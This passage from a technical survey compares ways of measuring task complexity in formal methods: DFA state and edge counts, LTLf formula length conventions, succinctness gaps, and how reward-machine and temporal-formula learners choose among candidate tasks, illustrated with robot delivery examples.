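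In a second model, the learner can ask whether a particular trace belongs to the task (a membership query) or propose an automaton and receive a counterexample if it is wrong (an equivalence query). Dana Angluin's L* algorithm learns DFAs efficiently from these queries. Fisman and colleagues argue that no algorithm can do the same for propositional guards in time polynomial in the number of propositions, n. In their proof, a guard is true on only one of the 2^n labels, and the teacher keeps answering no, so the learner must try nearly all of them.

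The argument works for membership queries but appears to have a gap for equivalence queries. A learner can first propose the automaton that accepts nothing. The only possible counterexample is the one label on which the guard is true, and the learner's next proposal can then be correct. To avoid revealing this label, a teacher has to switch to a guard that is true on more labels, and that guard may be far longer than the proof allows.

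The guard language matters here too. Fisman and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier one by George Argyros and Loris D'Antoni, who showed that symbolic automata are efficiently learnable from queries when the guards are BDDs. The two results use different measures of size. The number of nodes in a BDD can be exponential in the number of propositions, so time that is polynomial in the nodes can be exponential in the propositions.

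### Guards that read the environment's state

All of these guards require someone to choose the propositions and write a labelling function. The machines in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, March 2026) need neither. Their guards are arithmetic conditions on the environment's state, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3", and each transition outputs a reward. (An earlier paper by Zhou and Li uses the name "symbolic reward machine" for machines whose guards can inspect the whole history.) In one task, a robot in an office must visit two rooms in order and return to its starting point, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10. An automaton that treated each position as a separate letter would need 165 transitions out of every state on a grid of 15 by 11 cells, and infinitely many in the continuous version of the office.

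Their learner begins with a one-state machine and trains the robot on it. Whenever the environment gives a different reward from the one the machine predicts, the learner stores the run as a counterexample and looks for a new machine that fits all the stored runs. A constraint solver searches for a machine with one state, then two, and so on until it finds one that fits. The user supplies either the guards or a template for them. In the experiments, the template is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each variable, or everything outside such a box, and the solver fills in the bounds. The result has the fewest states possible for a fixed number of guards per state, but the search has no rule for choosing among boxes that fit.

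When the user supplied the guards, the learned machine for the office task had one state fewer than the true one. Every run ends when the robot earns the reward of 10, so the true machine's final state never affects a reward. With templates on the grid, the learned boxes had the wrong edges, but the errors fell between cells, where the robot never stands. In the continuous office, the box for the first room missed its true edges by 0.002 or less. The learned machine therefore gives the wrong reward in a thin strip around the room, where the robot has a small but positive chance of ending up.

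Krug and Neider prove that their learner converges to an equivalent machine in the limit if the templates can express the true guards and every sequence of states keeps recurring. Fisman and colleagues' method for intervals would find the edges exactly from a finite sample, but only because the sample contains the smallest number in each interval. A robot moving through continuous space is unlikely to produce such a sample, because it almost never stops exactly on an edge.

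## Measuring the length of temporal formulas

A temporal formula has no states, so a single number can measure both its conditions on each step and how it connects steps over time. This is usually the formula's length, the number of nodes in its syntax tree. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) counts every occurrence of an operator or letter, so F(a ∧ F b) has length 5.

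Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, define two other measures. One is the number of distinct subformulas, which counts a repeated part only once. The other is nesting depth, the largest number of temporal operators inside one another. The three measures differ on "the robot is at the desk with coffee at two different steps":

F((a ∧ b) ∧ X F(a ∧ b))

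This formula has length 10 but only 7 distinct subformulas, because a ∧ b, which has three nodes, appears twice. The nesting depth is 3, because an F is inside an X, which is inside another F.

Tasks whose formulas repeat themselves are shorter when only distinct subformulas are counted. One example is "eventually an odd number of the propositions hold", with ten propositions. The formula built by halving the set of propositions repeatedly has 224 nodes, even if a negated proposition counts as one node. The formula can also be built by adding one proposition at a time. If x stands for "an odd number so far" and p is the next proposition, the new formula is (x ∧ ¬p) ∨ (¬x ∧ p). It contains x twice but adds only six distinct subformulas, so the whole task needs 56.

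Nesting depth ignores Boolean structure. All 254 tasks of the form "eventually f" can be written with depth 1, so depth distinguishes them no better than the state count does. Depth is more useful for proving that a formula must be long, because a formula of depth d has at least d + 1 nodes.

### The choice of operators

Like De Giacomo and Vardi, Boker and colleagues treat F and G as abbreviations. De Giacomo and colleagues instead include F and G among the basic operators. In *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]*, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2026) also count a negated proposition as a single node. These conventions give the four candidates from the delivery example the following lengths, as written:

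| Task | F and G spelled out | F and G as operators | Negated propositions also count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| F(a ∧ b) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| ¬b U a | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| F a ∧ G ¬c | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The tasks F(a ∧ b) and ¬b U a have the same length in the middle column, but ¬b U a is shorter in the other two. A learner that prefers short formulas could therefore choose between them based on how length is counted.

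Removing an operator can have a larger effect. With X, F and G but no U, no formula expresses ¬b U a. Consider two long runs in which the labels {a} and {b} alternate, with long stretches of {} before and between them. The run where {a} comes first succeeds, and the run where {b} comes first fails. X reaches only a fixed number of steps ahead, which isn't far enough to reach the first {a} or {b}, and F doesn't distinguish the runs because both labels occur later in each.

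Adding past operators makes the task expressible again. Let Y φ ("yesterday") mean that φ held at the previous step, and O φ ("once") that φ holds now or held earlier. Then the formula F(a ∧ ¬Y O b), which has length 7, means that at some point the robot has coffee without having visited the desk before. This is the same task as ¬b U a. Past operators cannot always replace U, however. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) restates the known result that a logic with "eventually" operators in both directions, but without U and its past counterpart, is strictly less expressive than the full logic.

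Release (R) is another optional operator. The formula φ R ψ requires ψ at every step up to and including the first step where φ holds, or at every step if φ never holds. For example, a R ¬c means "don't touch a vase before you get coffee or at the moment you get it". This formula has length 4, and the equivalent ¬(¬a U c) has length 5.

Including the release operator R shortens formulas more if negation may appear only in front of propositions. Without R, φ R ψ then becomes (ψ U (φ ∧ ψ)) ∨ G ψ, which contains ψ three times. If ten releases are nested in the position of ψ, this rewriting produces 3^10 = 59,049 copies of the innermost formula, but each release adds only a few distinct subformulas.

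The choice of basic symbols can even change which of two tasks is simpler. Mascle and colleagues build formulas from letters, with exactly one letter at each step, and allow no negation. If each of the eight labels in the delivery example is such a letter, "eventually a" must list the four labels that contain a. This takes four letters, three "or"s and an F, for a length of 8. "Eventually a and b" lists only two labels and has length 4, so the more specific task is now simpler. "Eventually a" also has the same length as "eventually an odd number of the three facts hold".

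### Counting from the start and from the end

Consider two tasks that are mirror images of each other. In the first, the robot must hold coffee at the k-th step. The formula puts k − 1 copies of X in front of a:

X^(k−1) a

The formula has length k. Its smallest DFA has k + 2 states, with k for counting the steps up to the k-th, one accepting sink and one rejecting sink.

In the second task, the robot must hold coffee at the k-th step from the end. A formula can look for a step that has coffee and exactly k − 1 steps after it:

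F(a ∧ X^(k−1) ¬X *true*)

The formula's length is k + 5. This is an upper bound on the minimum length, since shorter formulas may exist. For k = 1, G F a expresses the task with three nodes instead of six.

The smallest DFA for the second task has 2^k states. The four states for "a holds at the last step but one" were the case k = 2. The trace could end at any point, so any of the last k steps read may turn out to be the k-th from the end. If two pasts of k steps differ in whether the robot held coffee at the i-th step, adding the same i − 1 steps to both makes that step the k-th from the end, so one trace succeeds and the other fails. Each of the 2^k patterns of coffee and no coffee over k steps therefore needs its own state. Shorter pasts need no extra states, because they behave as if steps without coffee had come before them.

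For k = 10, the second task has a formula of 15 nodes and a DFA of 1,024 states. "Coffee at the fifteenth step" also has a formula of 15 nodes, but its DFA has 17 states. The two tasks are about equally simple when measured by formula length, because the operator F can specify a step by what happens after it.

### Past and future operators

Pure-past logic has only past operators and evaluates a formula at the last step of the trace. Y takes the place of X, O takes the place of F, and S ("since") takes the place of U. The formula ¬Y *true* marks the first step, just as ¬X *true* marks the last. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, recall that pure-past logic and LTLf express exactly the same tasks. The lengths differ, however, and the mirror pair changes places:

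| Task, with k = 10 | LTLf formula | Pure-past formula | DFA states |
|---|---|---|---|
| a at the k-th step | X^(k−1) a: 10 nodes | O(a ∧ Y^(k−1) ¬Y *true*): 15 nodes | 12 |
| a at the k-th step from the end | F(a ∧ X^(k−1) ¬X *true*): 15 nodes | Y^(k−1) a: 10 nodes | 1,024 |

Here the choice of direction costs only five nodes. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, showed that it can cost exponentially many. Their task is "some later step has exactly the same label as the first step". With m propositions, a pure-past formula for it is

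O(Y *true* ∧ ⋀ (p ↔ Y O(p ∧ ¬Y *true*)))

where the large "and" has one part for each proposition p. The formula looks for a step after the first at which every proposition has the truth value it had at the first step. Its length is 10m + 3 if ↔ ("if and only if") counts as a connective, which is 103 for ten propositions. The printed version omits Y *true*, and so also accepts every trace that begins with the label {}, but this is easily repaired.

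LTLf has no operator for looking back at the first step. The property can still be written as a disjunction over all 2^m labels, where each disjunct requires the trace to begin with one label and contain it again later, but this formula has exponentially many nodes. Every equivalent LTLf formula also grows exponentially.

To prove this, suppose ψ is an LTLf formula for the task. Then F ψ means "some label occurs twice", and ¬F ψ, which is only two nodes longer than ψ, means "no label occurs twice". Now take three propositions, a, b and c, and a run of eight steps. The first four steps go through the four combinations of b and c, each with or without a, which gives 2^4 = 16 possible first halves. The last four steps go through the same combinations with the value of a flipped, so all eight labels are different and the automaton must accept.

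Even a nondeterministic automaton needs a different halfway state for each of the 16 first halves. If two first halves shared a state, the automaton would also accept the first half of one run followed by the second half of the other, which repeats a label. With m propositions, the same argument gives at least 2^(2^(m−1)) states. An LTLf formula has an equivalent nondeterministic automaton whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length, so the length of ψ must grow at least in proportion to 2^m.

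The published proof applies the counting argument to "some label occurs twice" instead of to its negation. That step fails because a nondeterministic automaton can guess which label will recur, so it needs only 2^m + 2 states. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2025) repeat the step in the journal version, *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*. The theorem still holds, because using the negation repairs the proof.

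The opposite gap follows by symmetry, so neither logic is more compact overall. Replacing every future operator with its past counterpart gives a formula of the same length that accepts exactly the reversed traces, a theorem that Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2020) also use in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*. The task "some earlier step has exactly the same label as the last step" therefore has a short LTLf formula, but its pure-past formulas are exponentially long.

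A logic with both kinds of operator has short formulas for both tasks, but not for "some label occurs twice". The counting argument applies to any logic whose formulas have equivalent nondeterministic automata of at most exponential size, including the combined logic.

### Parity over time

No LTLf formula expresses the two-state task "the trace has an even number of steps". This follows from a general theorem by Boker and colleagues, which extends one by Pierre Wolper. If a trace repeats a block of steps more than d times in a row, changing the number of repetitions to any other number greater than d does not change the truth value of a formula of nesting depth d. In particular, among traces that repeat one fixed label, the formula has the same truth value on every trace longer than d steps.

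In such a uniform trace, whether a formula holds at a step depends only on how many steps remain. A proposition has the same truth value at every step, and Boolean connectives add no dependence on length. If φ has a constant truth value whenever more than d steps remain, X φ has one whenever more than d + 1 remain, because X moves forward by one step. The operator U doesn't raise this threshold. When more steps remain than the threshold, φ U ψ is true if ψ holds and false if neither φ nor ψ holds. If only φ holds, φ U ψ has the same truth value as it does at the threshold, however many steps remain.

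No LTLf formula can express "an even number of steps". A formula of nesting depth d has the same truth value on uniform traces of d + 1 and d + 2 steps. One of these lengths is even and the other odd, so the formula misclassifies one of the traces.

A learner never sees all traces, however, and any finite collection does have a formula that fits it. Suppose the learner receives every trace of up to N steps, marked positive if the number of steps is even. The formula must distinguish N − 1 steps from N, so its nesting depth must be at least N − 1 and its length at least N. One formula that fits the data alternates X and ¬:

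X ¬X ¬X … ¬X *true*

The formula has N − 1 copies of X, so its depth is N − 1 and its length is 2N − 2. For N = 4, it is X ¬X ¬X *true*, which has six nodes. This formula correctly rejects traces of one or three steps and accepts traces of two or four, but it also accepts every longer trace. The learner therefore needs a deeper formula when traces of five steps arrive, and again at each later length. For N = 100, the shortest formula that fits has between 100 and 198 nodes.

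A learner that minimises states does not have this problem. With three propositions, there are 72 traces of one or two steps. All the one-step traces fail and all the two-step traces succeed. No one-state automaton fits them, and only one two-state task does, because every label must lead from the initial state to the other state and back. Longer traces are consistent with this automaton, so adding them does not change it.

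LTLf also cannot express "the robot holds coffee at every second step", although a designer might well want this property. Three states are enough for a DFA: one for odd steps, one for even steps and a rejecting sink. Suppose the property requires coffee only at even-numbered steps, and take traces in which the robot holds coffee for i steps, lacks it for one and then holds it again. Whether such a trace satisfies the property depends on whether i is even or odd, and no LTLf formula can distinguish the two cases for all i.

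LTLf can express a task exactly when the task has a counter-free DFA. Boker and colleagues call an automaton counter-free if, whenever repeating a sequence of labels several times leads from a state back to itself, a single copy of the sequence does too. The automaton for an even number of steps is not counter-free, because two steps lead from a state back to itself but one step does not.

In a two-state automaton, each label can lead to the first state, lead to the second, leave the state unchanged or swap the two states. The automaton is counter-free if no label swaps them. With three propositions, 12,354 of the 130,304 two-state tasks are counter-free. The other 117,950 have no LTLf formula, so a ranking by formula length omits more than nine tenths of the two-state tasks, which all tie for second place by state count.

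An additional operator can make such tasks expressible. *LTL can be more succinct* describes an extension of temporal logic that can test the remainder when ℓ, the number of steps so far, is divided by a fixed number. In this logic, F(¬X *true* ∧ ℓ ≡ 0 mod 2) means that ℓ is even at the last step. If the test counts as one node, the formula has length 6, the same as the formula for "get coffee and never touch a vase".

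## Where the three rankings disagree

State count, edge count and formula length disagree even on simple errands. Let a, b and c now mean that the robot is handing over coffee, mail and a parcel. It can hand over two or three items at the same step if they go to the same desk. A designer who wants all three deliveries could mean any of these tasks:

- any order: the robot hands over each item at some step
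- relaxed order: coffee, then mail, then the parcel, but deliveries may share a step
- strict order: the same sequence, with each delivery at a later step than the one before

The trace ⟨{a}, {b}, {c}⟩ belongs to all three tasks, ⟨{a, b, c}⟩ only to the first two, and ⟨{c}, {b}, {a}⟩ only to the first.

| Task | Formula | States | Edges | Formula length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 8 | 27 | 8 |
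| Relaxed order | F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Strict order | F(a ∧ X F(b ∧ X F c)) | 4 | 7 | 10 |

For the any-order task, the automaton must keep track of which items the robot has delivered. Each of the eight possible sets of items needs its own state. If one set contains coffee and another doesn't, a single step that delivers everything except coffee can complete the task from the first set but not from the second. Each label adds its items to the current set, so an edge leads from one set to another exactly when the second contains the first. For each edge, each of the three items is in neither set, in both, or only in the second, which gives 3^3 = 27 edges.

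For the two ordered tasks, the automaton only counts how many items the robot has delivered in sequence, from zero to three. All four states are necessary because delivering only the items that remain at a given stage, one per step, completes the task from that stage but not from any earlier one. In relaxed order, one label can complete several stages, so every state has an edge to itself and to each later state, for a total of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 edges. In strict order, a label completes at most one stage, so there are only four self-loops and three forward edges, for a total of seven.

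The guards widen the gap: they have 7 nodes in total in the strict-order automaton, 24 in the relaxed-order one and 83 in the any-order one. Each of the seven strict-order guards is a single literal or *true*, while in relaxed order, skipping from the start to the second stage takes the guard a ∧ b ∧ ¬c.

Each formula has at least eight nodes, made up of three propositions, two "and"s and three Fs. The formula for strict order also has two Xs, for a total of ten. Writing F as *true* U would add three nodes to each formula, so their ranking by size would not change.

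Suppose a learner's traces have narrowed the choice to these three tasks. If the learner minimises states, it rejects the any-order task and can't choose between the other two. If it minimises edges, it picks the strict-order task. If it minimises the length of these formulas, it rejects the strict-order task and can't choose between the other two.

### Reversals that don't depend on clumsy formulas

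The state and edge counts are exact, but the formula lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter equivalent formula might exist. We need a lower bound on the length of one task's formulas to be sure of a reversal.

Strict order with a fourth item, d, provides one. Every formula for this task must mention all four propositions, and joining them takes at least three more nodes. It also needs at least three nested Xs. If the robot hands over all four items at every step, a trace with three steps fails and a trace with four succeeds. By the argument about uniform traces in the previous section, only nested Xs can distinguish these lengths. The shortest formula therefore has at least ten nodes.

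| Task | States | Edges | Shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order, three items | 8 | 27 | at most 8 nodes |
| Relaxed order, three items | 4 | 10 | at most 8 nodes |
| Strict order, four items | 5 | 9 | at least 10 nodes |

The any-order task with three items has a shorter formula than the strict-order task with four, but it is more complex by both automaton measures. The automaton measures also disagree with each other, since the relaxed-order task with three items has fewer states than the strict-order task with four but more edges.

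### Larger numbers of goals

With n goals, the same derivations give the following sizes.

| Task | States | Edges | Formula length | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | 2^n | 3^n | 3n − 1 | 1,024 states, 59,049 edges, 29 nodes |
| Relaxed order | n + 1 | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 3n − 1 | 11 states, 66 edges, 29 nodes |
| Strict order | n + 1 | 2n + 1 | 4n − 2 | 11 states, 21 edges, 38 nodes |

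The first two formulas remain tied at every n, while their automata move further and further apart.

Converting everything to bits puts the notations on a common scale. With three propositions, the transition-table formula gives 8 · 8 · 3 + 8 = 200 bits for the any-order task and 4 · 8 · 2 + 4 = 68 bits for either kind of ordered task. The temporal formulas can be written with ten symbols: a, b, c, ¬, ∧, ∨, X, F, G and U. Putting each operator before its arguments makes brackets unnecessary, and each symbol takes log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. Either formula of length 8 takes about 27 bits, and the strict-order formula takes about 33.

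A task's formula is sometimes longer than its table. "Eventually an odd number of the three propositions hold" takes 18 bits as a table. A formula for it must contain each proposition both plain and negated, so it needs at least six occurrences of propositions, five connectives and one negation, or about 40 bits. This task is much simpler than any order when ranked by table length, but more complex when ranked by formula length.

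The table is also a wasteful way to write down the any-order automaton. The circuit encoding from *Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* needs only one bit of memory per item. Three OR gates update the bits, and two AND gates test whether all of them are set. Relaxed order also needs three OR gates and two AND gates, because each bit after the first switches on when its item arrives and the previous bit is on. Strict order uses the same gates but reads the previous bit's old value. All three tasks therefore have five-gate circuits. The any-order task is complex only under a measure that counts every state or entry separately.

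### Unordered goals in a single automaton

Three two-state automata running side by side, one for each goal, could check the formula F a ∧ F b ∧ F c with six states and nine edges in total. A single automaton needs a state for every combination of their states, so its state count is the product of theirs. For ten goals, the separate automata would have 20 states in total and the single automaton would have 1,024.

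A nondeterministic automaton still needs at least 2^n states for n goals, by the same halfway-state argument as for repeated labels. For each set of goals, take a past that achieves exactly that set and a continuation that achieves exactly the rest. Swapping the continuations of two different sets gives at least one trace that is missing a goal, so each set needs its own halfway state.

Reward machines have the same problem, which affects how long an agent takes to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent with N unordered subtasks has 2^N machine states to learn about and up to N! orders to explore. In their running example, an agent on a grid collects boxes one at a time and takes each to a station. They replace the ordinary machine with three new notations that build on one another.

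The first, a numeric reward machine, uses a variable that counts the uncollected boxes. Its transitions can test whether the count has just fallen, reached zero or stayed the same. The machine needs only two states before the task is complete, however many boxes there are, because the labels supply the count. Something outside the machine must therefore keep track of the boxes. The agent also can't learn directly from this machine, because one state covers many stages of progress.

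The second notation, an agenda reward machine, unfolds those stages again. It labels each state with its distance from the start, the set of remaining subtasks (the agenda) and the current objective, and it merges states that have the same label.

Finally, a coupled reward machine splits each state in which several subtasks are open into one state per open subtask, and the agent occupies all of these at once. This increases the number of states to n · 2^(n−1) plus a final one for n unordered goals with nothing to do in between, or 5,121 for ten goals. But each state now belongs to a single subtask, so the agent can learn one policy per subtask, or ten for ten goals, and reuse it wherever that subtask comes up. To choose the next subtask, the agent uses a separate table of the estimated number of steps from each machine state to the end. The table can still grow exponentially, but each entry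 is a single number.

Levina and colleagues compared their algorithm with four existing methods in four environments, giving each run a million steps and at most 40 hours:

- Box delivery: With two boxes, a hierarchical method learned fastest. With eight, that method failed to converge, while the coupled algorithm found an optimal policy. Ordinary machines ran out of memory beyond five boxes.
- Coffee delivery to several offices: The coupled algorithm again did better than the baselines, including on the largest task, with six offices.
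- Touching moving balls: The coupled algorithm converged fastest on tasks with up to five balls. A version that rewarded each subtask separately settled on worse policies, because the best way to reach one ball depends on which comes next.
- A simulated running robot: With three positions to visit, the coupled algorithm started more slowly than some baselines. With four, it was the only one to succeed.

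Levina and colleagues also claim that their algorithm still guarantees a globally optimal policy when the agent stores its values in a table. The claim appears to need a further condition, because an agent that reuses one policy for a subtask can't do the subtask differently the second time. Suppose a robot stands at cell 0 of a corridor with coffee machines at cells −1 and 2. It must fetch coffee, return to cell 0, fetch coffee again and take it to cell 3. The best plan takes five steps, using the machine at −1 first and then the one at 2. With a single fixed policy for "fetch coffee", the robot uses the same machine both times it starts from cell 0, so it takes seven steps. An ordinary reward machine has separate states for the two visits, so it can represent the better plan.

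The user of a coupled machine specifies the task and declares which subtasks are unordered, so the experiments test learning to perform a task, not inferring it. But they show that the state count of an ordinary machine can greatly overstate how much an agent has to learn. If we count subtask policies instead, each of our three delivery tasks has three.

### Translating formulas into automata

The any-order task shows that translating an LTLf formula into an automaton can increase its size exponentially. The worst case for a DFA is doubly exponential, as Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) recall in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*. The first exponential comes from the nondeterministic automaton, which guesses at each step which subformulas are true of the rest of the trace. With k subformulas, there are up to 2^k possible guesses. The second comes from making the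 automaton deterministic, because each DFA state has to record the set of guesses that are still possible, and there are up to 2^(2^k) such sets.

Some short formulas need DFAs this large. One example is the task "some earlier step has exactly the same label as the last step". With m propositions, reversing the pure-past formula from the previous section gives an LTLf formula of length 10m + 3. The DFA must record which labels have occurred so far, because if a label has occurred in one trace but not in another, adding it to the end of both satisfies the task only in the first. For each non-empty set of labels, the DFA must also record whether the latest label was a repeat. It therefore needs 2^(2^m + 1) − 1 states, including the initial state.

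| Propositions | Formula length | DFA states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 31 |
| 3 | 33 | 511 |
| 4 | 43 | 131,071 |
| 5 | 53 | about 8.6 billion |

Related problems give other lower bounds. Bansal and colleagues study infinite runs in which every finite prefix satisfies a given LTLf formula. They prove that, for some formulas of length ℓ, even a nondeterministic automaton for these runs needs 2^(2^Ω(√ℓ)) states, where Ω(√ℓ) means at least a constant times √ℓ. Removing the rejecting states from a DFA for the formula gives an automaton for exactly these runs, so the DFA must be about as large. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) gives a bound for formulas over infinite traces. It encodes a trace that ends in a repeating loop as a finite word made of the opening part, a separator and one copy of the loop. For some formulas of length proportional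 to n, a DFA that recognises the codes of the satisfying traces needs at least 2^(2^n) states.

### Translating automata into formulas

In the opposite direction, an automaton can be translated into a temporal formula only if it is counter-free. The length of that formula depends on how we count labels.

Under the measures used here, the number of states does not limit the length of the formula. With ten propositions, there are 2^1024 − 2 tasks of the form "eventually f", all with two states. Formulas over these propositions use 18 symbols: the propositions, *true*, three Boolean connectives and four temporal operators. There are so few formulas of up to 245 nodes that more than three quarters of these tasks need a formula of at least 246. The any-order task over the same ten propositions has 1,024 states but a formula of 29 nodes.

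Theorists usually set this effect aside by treating each label as a single letter. Thomas Wilke proved in 1999 that a counter-free DFA then has an equivalent formula of at most doubly exponential length. McCabe-Dansted, French and colleagues (2013), in *Specifying Robustness*, outline his proof and give the bound as

m · 2^(2^O(n ln n))

for n states and m letters, where O(n ln n) means at most a constant times n ln n. The expression n ln n is the natural logarithm of n^n, the number of functions from n states to themselves. Every sequence of letters acts on an automaton as one of these functions, by sending each state to the state where the sequence ends.

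For automata on infinite traces, Boker and colleagues proved a triply exponential upper bound in 2022. They first break the automaton into a cascade, a chain of simple automata that each read the input letter and the current states of the automata before them. In each simple automaton, a letter either leaves every state unchanged or sends all states to the same one. The cascade for an automaton with n states may need up to 2^n levels, each with up to 2^n states.

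They then write formulas stating that the cascade gets from one configuration to another without passing through a third. This is hard because an automaton's state summarises the past, while a formula in this logic can only describe the future. The formula for each level contains formulas for the level below, with more formulas of that lower level nested inside them, so each additional level roughly squares the length. The length is therefore doubly exponential in the number of levels, which is itself exponential in n.

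The construction also works on finite traces. Wilke's bound is smaller there, but with this construction, the reader can see from the formula's form when a task only forbids something from ever happening.

These bounds may be far too high. Boker and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had proved any lower bound above linear. They settled only the case of a single letter, where the task depends only on the number of steps. In that case, if a DFA with n states has an equivalent formula, it has one of length proportional to n, and some tasks need that length. For nondeterministic automata the growth is quadratic. For example, six states are enough for the task "the number of steps is a sum of fives and sixes". The largest number that isn't such a sum is 19, so a formula needs at least 19 nested temporal operators to distinguish 19 steps from 20.

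| Translation, with each letter counted as one symbol | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf formula to nondeterministic automaton | exponential | exponential |
| LTLf formula to DFA | doubly exponential | doubly exponential |
| Counter-free DFA to LTLf formula | doubly exponential | linear |
| Counter-free deterministic automaton on infinite traces to formula | triply exponential | linear |

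### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

A worst-case bound describes the most extreme task of each size, while a reversal concerns the order of two tasks, so a large gap does not imply a reversal. If every formula of length ℓ needed exactly 2^ℓ states, the gap would be exponential but the two rankings would be identical. Relaxed and strict order, by contrast, change places although they differ by only three edges and, as written, two nodes.

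Worst cases in separate steps of a translation don't always compound either. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) translates formulas over infinite traces into automata through a normal form that can be exponentially longer than the original formula. The total size is still doubly rather than triply exponential, because the normal form consists of exponentially many parts, each with an automaton that is at most doubly exponential in the original formula. Combining these automata multiplies their sizes, which only increases the constant in the upper exponent.

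Umili and colleagues remark in passing, without measuring it, that the DFA for an LTLf formula is often quite small in practice. This is plausible, since people rarely ask a robot to repeat a label it has produced before. But even if the automata are small, reversals can still occur, as the delivery tasks show.

The four candidates from the first delivery example and the three tasks at the start of this section make 21 pairs. With the formulas as written, state count and formula length rank one pair oppositely, "any order" and "strict order". Edge count and formula length do the same for that pair and for "relaxed order" and "strict order". In every other disagreement, one of the measures ties the two tasks. The seven tasks are hand-picked, so these proportions mean little. A designer who mostly writes checklists, like the tasks of Levina and colleagues, would see many more reversals than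 one who mostly writes step-by-step procedures. To estimate how often reversals occur, someone would have to collect tasks that designers wrote and measure each in all three ways.

Some reversals also make no difference to what the robot does. A learner that minimises edges would choose strict order, and one that minimises formula length would choose relaxed order. But if coffee, mail and parcel go to three different desks, the robot can never deliver two of them at the same step, so the two orders agree on every run that can occur.

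## What learners minimise and what they recover

Few published learners minimise exactly the state count, the edge count or the formula length. Reward machine learners come closest to minimising the state count. The learner in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, which first appeared in 2022, looks for the machine with the fewest states whose expected rewards lie within a known noise bound of every observed reward. It extends a constraint-based method by Xu and colleagues. According to the paper, a small machine is desirable because the agent learns faster with it and people can read it more easily.

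Parac and colleagues penalise edges and guards instead. Their logic program has one fact for every edge between different states and one rule for every literal in that edge's guard. They take this encoding from a 2021 learner by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. Self-loops add nothing to the program, because the machine stays in its state whenever no guard holds. If length means the number of atoms in the program, an edge adds 1 and each literal adds 3, so an edge with the guard a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c adds 10. The user also caps the number of states and the number of edges between any two states.

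*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) minimises the number of distinct subformulas in a temporal formula. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the algorithm constructs a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when some temporal formula with n distinct subformulas fits the sample. It runs a SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying truth assignments, on each Boolean formula and stops at the first one that is satisfiable. Neider and Gavran dismiss formulas that merely list the differences between positive and negative traces as overfitting. They want small formulas because people understand them more easily, and they state no preference among formulas that tie for smallest.

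In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) also look for the smallest formula but allow for sensor errors. Each observed trace stands for a group of traces that differ from it in at most k truth values. For example, with two propositions and k = 1, a two-step trace stands for five traces. The formula only has to classify one trace from each group correctly, and it may fail on a set fraction of the groups.

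| Learner | What it minimises or bounds | What has to fit |
|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* | states | every reward, within a noise bound |
| *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) | errors in predicting the next label, with a cap on states | no strict requirement |
| Shehab and colleagues (2025) | states | the expert's behaviour |
| Krug and Neider (2026) | states, for a fixed number of guards per state | every reward |
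| Parac and colleagues (2026) | program length plus penalties, with caps on states and edges | traces worth their penalty |
| Neider and Gavran (2018) | distinct subformulas | every trace |
| Fahim and colleagues (2026) | operators and propositions in the formula | one trace per group, for most groups |

### Learning from demonstrations without labels

All the learners in the table need a reward, a label or an expert's full pattern of behaviour. Often a designer can only show the robot the task once or twice. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS), infer a DFA from such demonstrations. They minimise the sum

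size(task) + θ · surprise(task)

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent pursuing the task would have produced the demonstrations. The assumed agent favours better actions but doesn't always take them. The size is the length of a binary description that lists the number of states, the accepting states and every transition that leads to a different state. With n states and m such transitions, it grows in proportion to m log n, so the transitions account for most of it.

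The test is an 8 × 8 grid where wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32 at each move. The agent must reach a yellow recharging tile and avoid red lava. If it gets wet on a blue water tile, it must visit a brown drying tile before it recharges. In one demonstration, the agent walks straight to the recharging tile. In the other, it slips into the water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for the recharging tile.

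The search generates its own labelled traces and learns from them. A SAT-based learner lists the 20 smallest DFAs that fit the current traces and samples one, favouring smaller ones. A planner then computes how an agent pursuing that task would behave, and the algorithm looks for a path that, if relabelled, would make the demonstrations less surprising. For example, if the current guess is "reach the recharging tile and avoid lava", the demonstrated detour is surprising because a direct path would also have succeeded. The algorithm therefore labels the direct path a failure, and the next DFA has to reject it.

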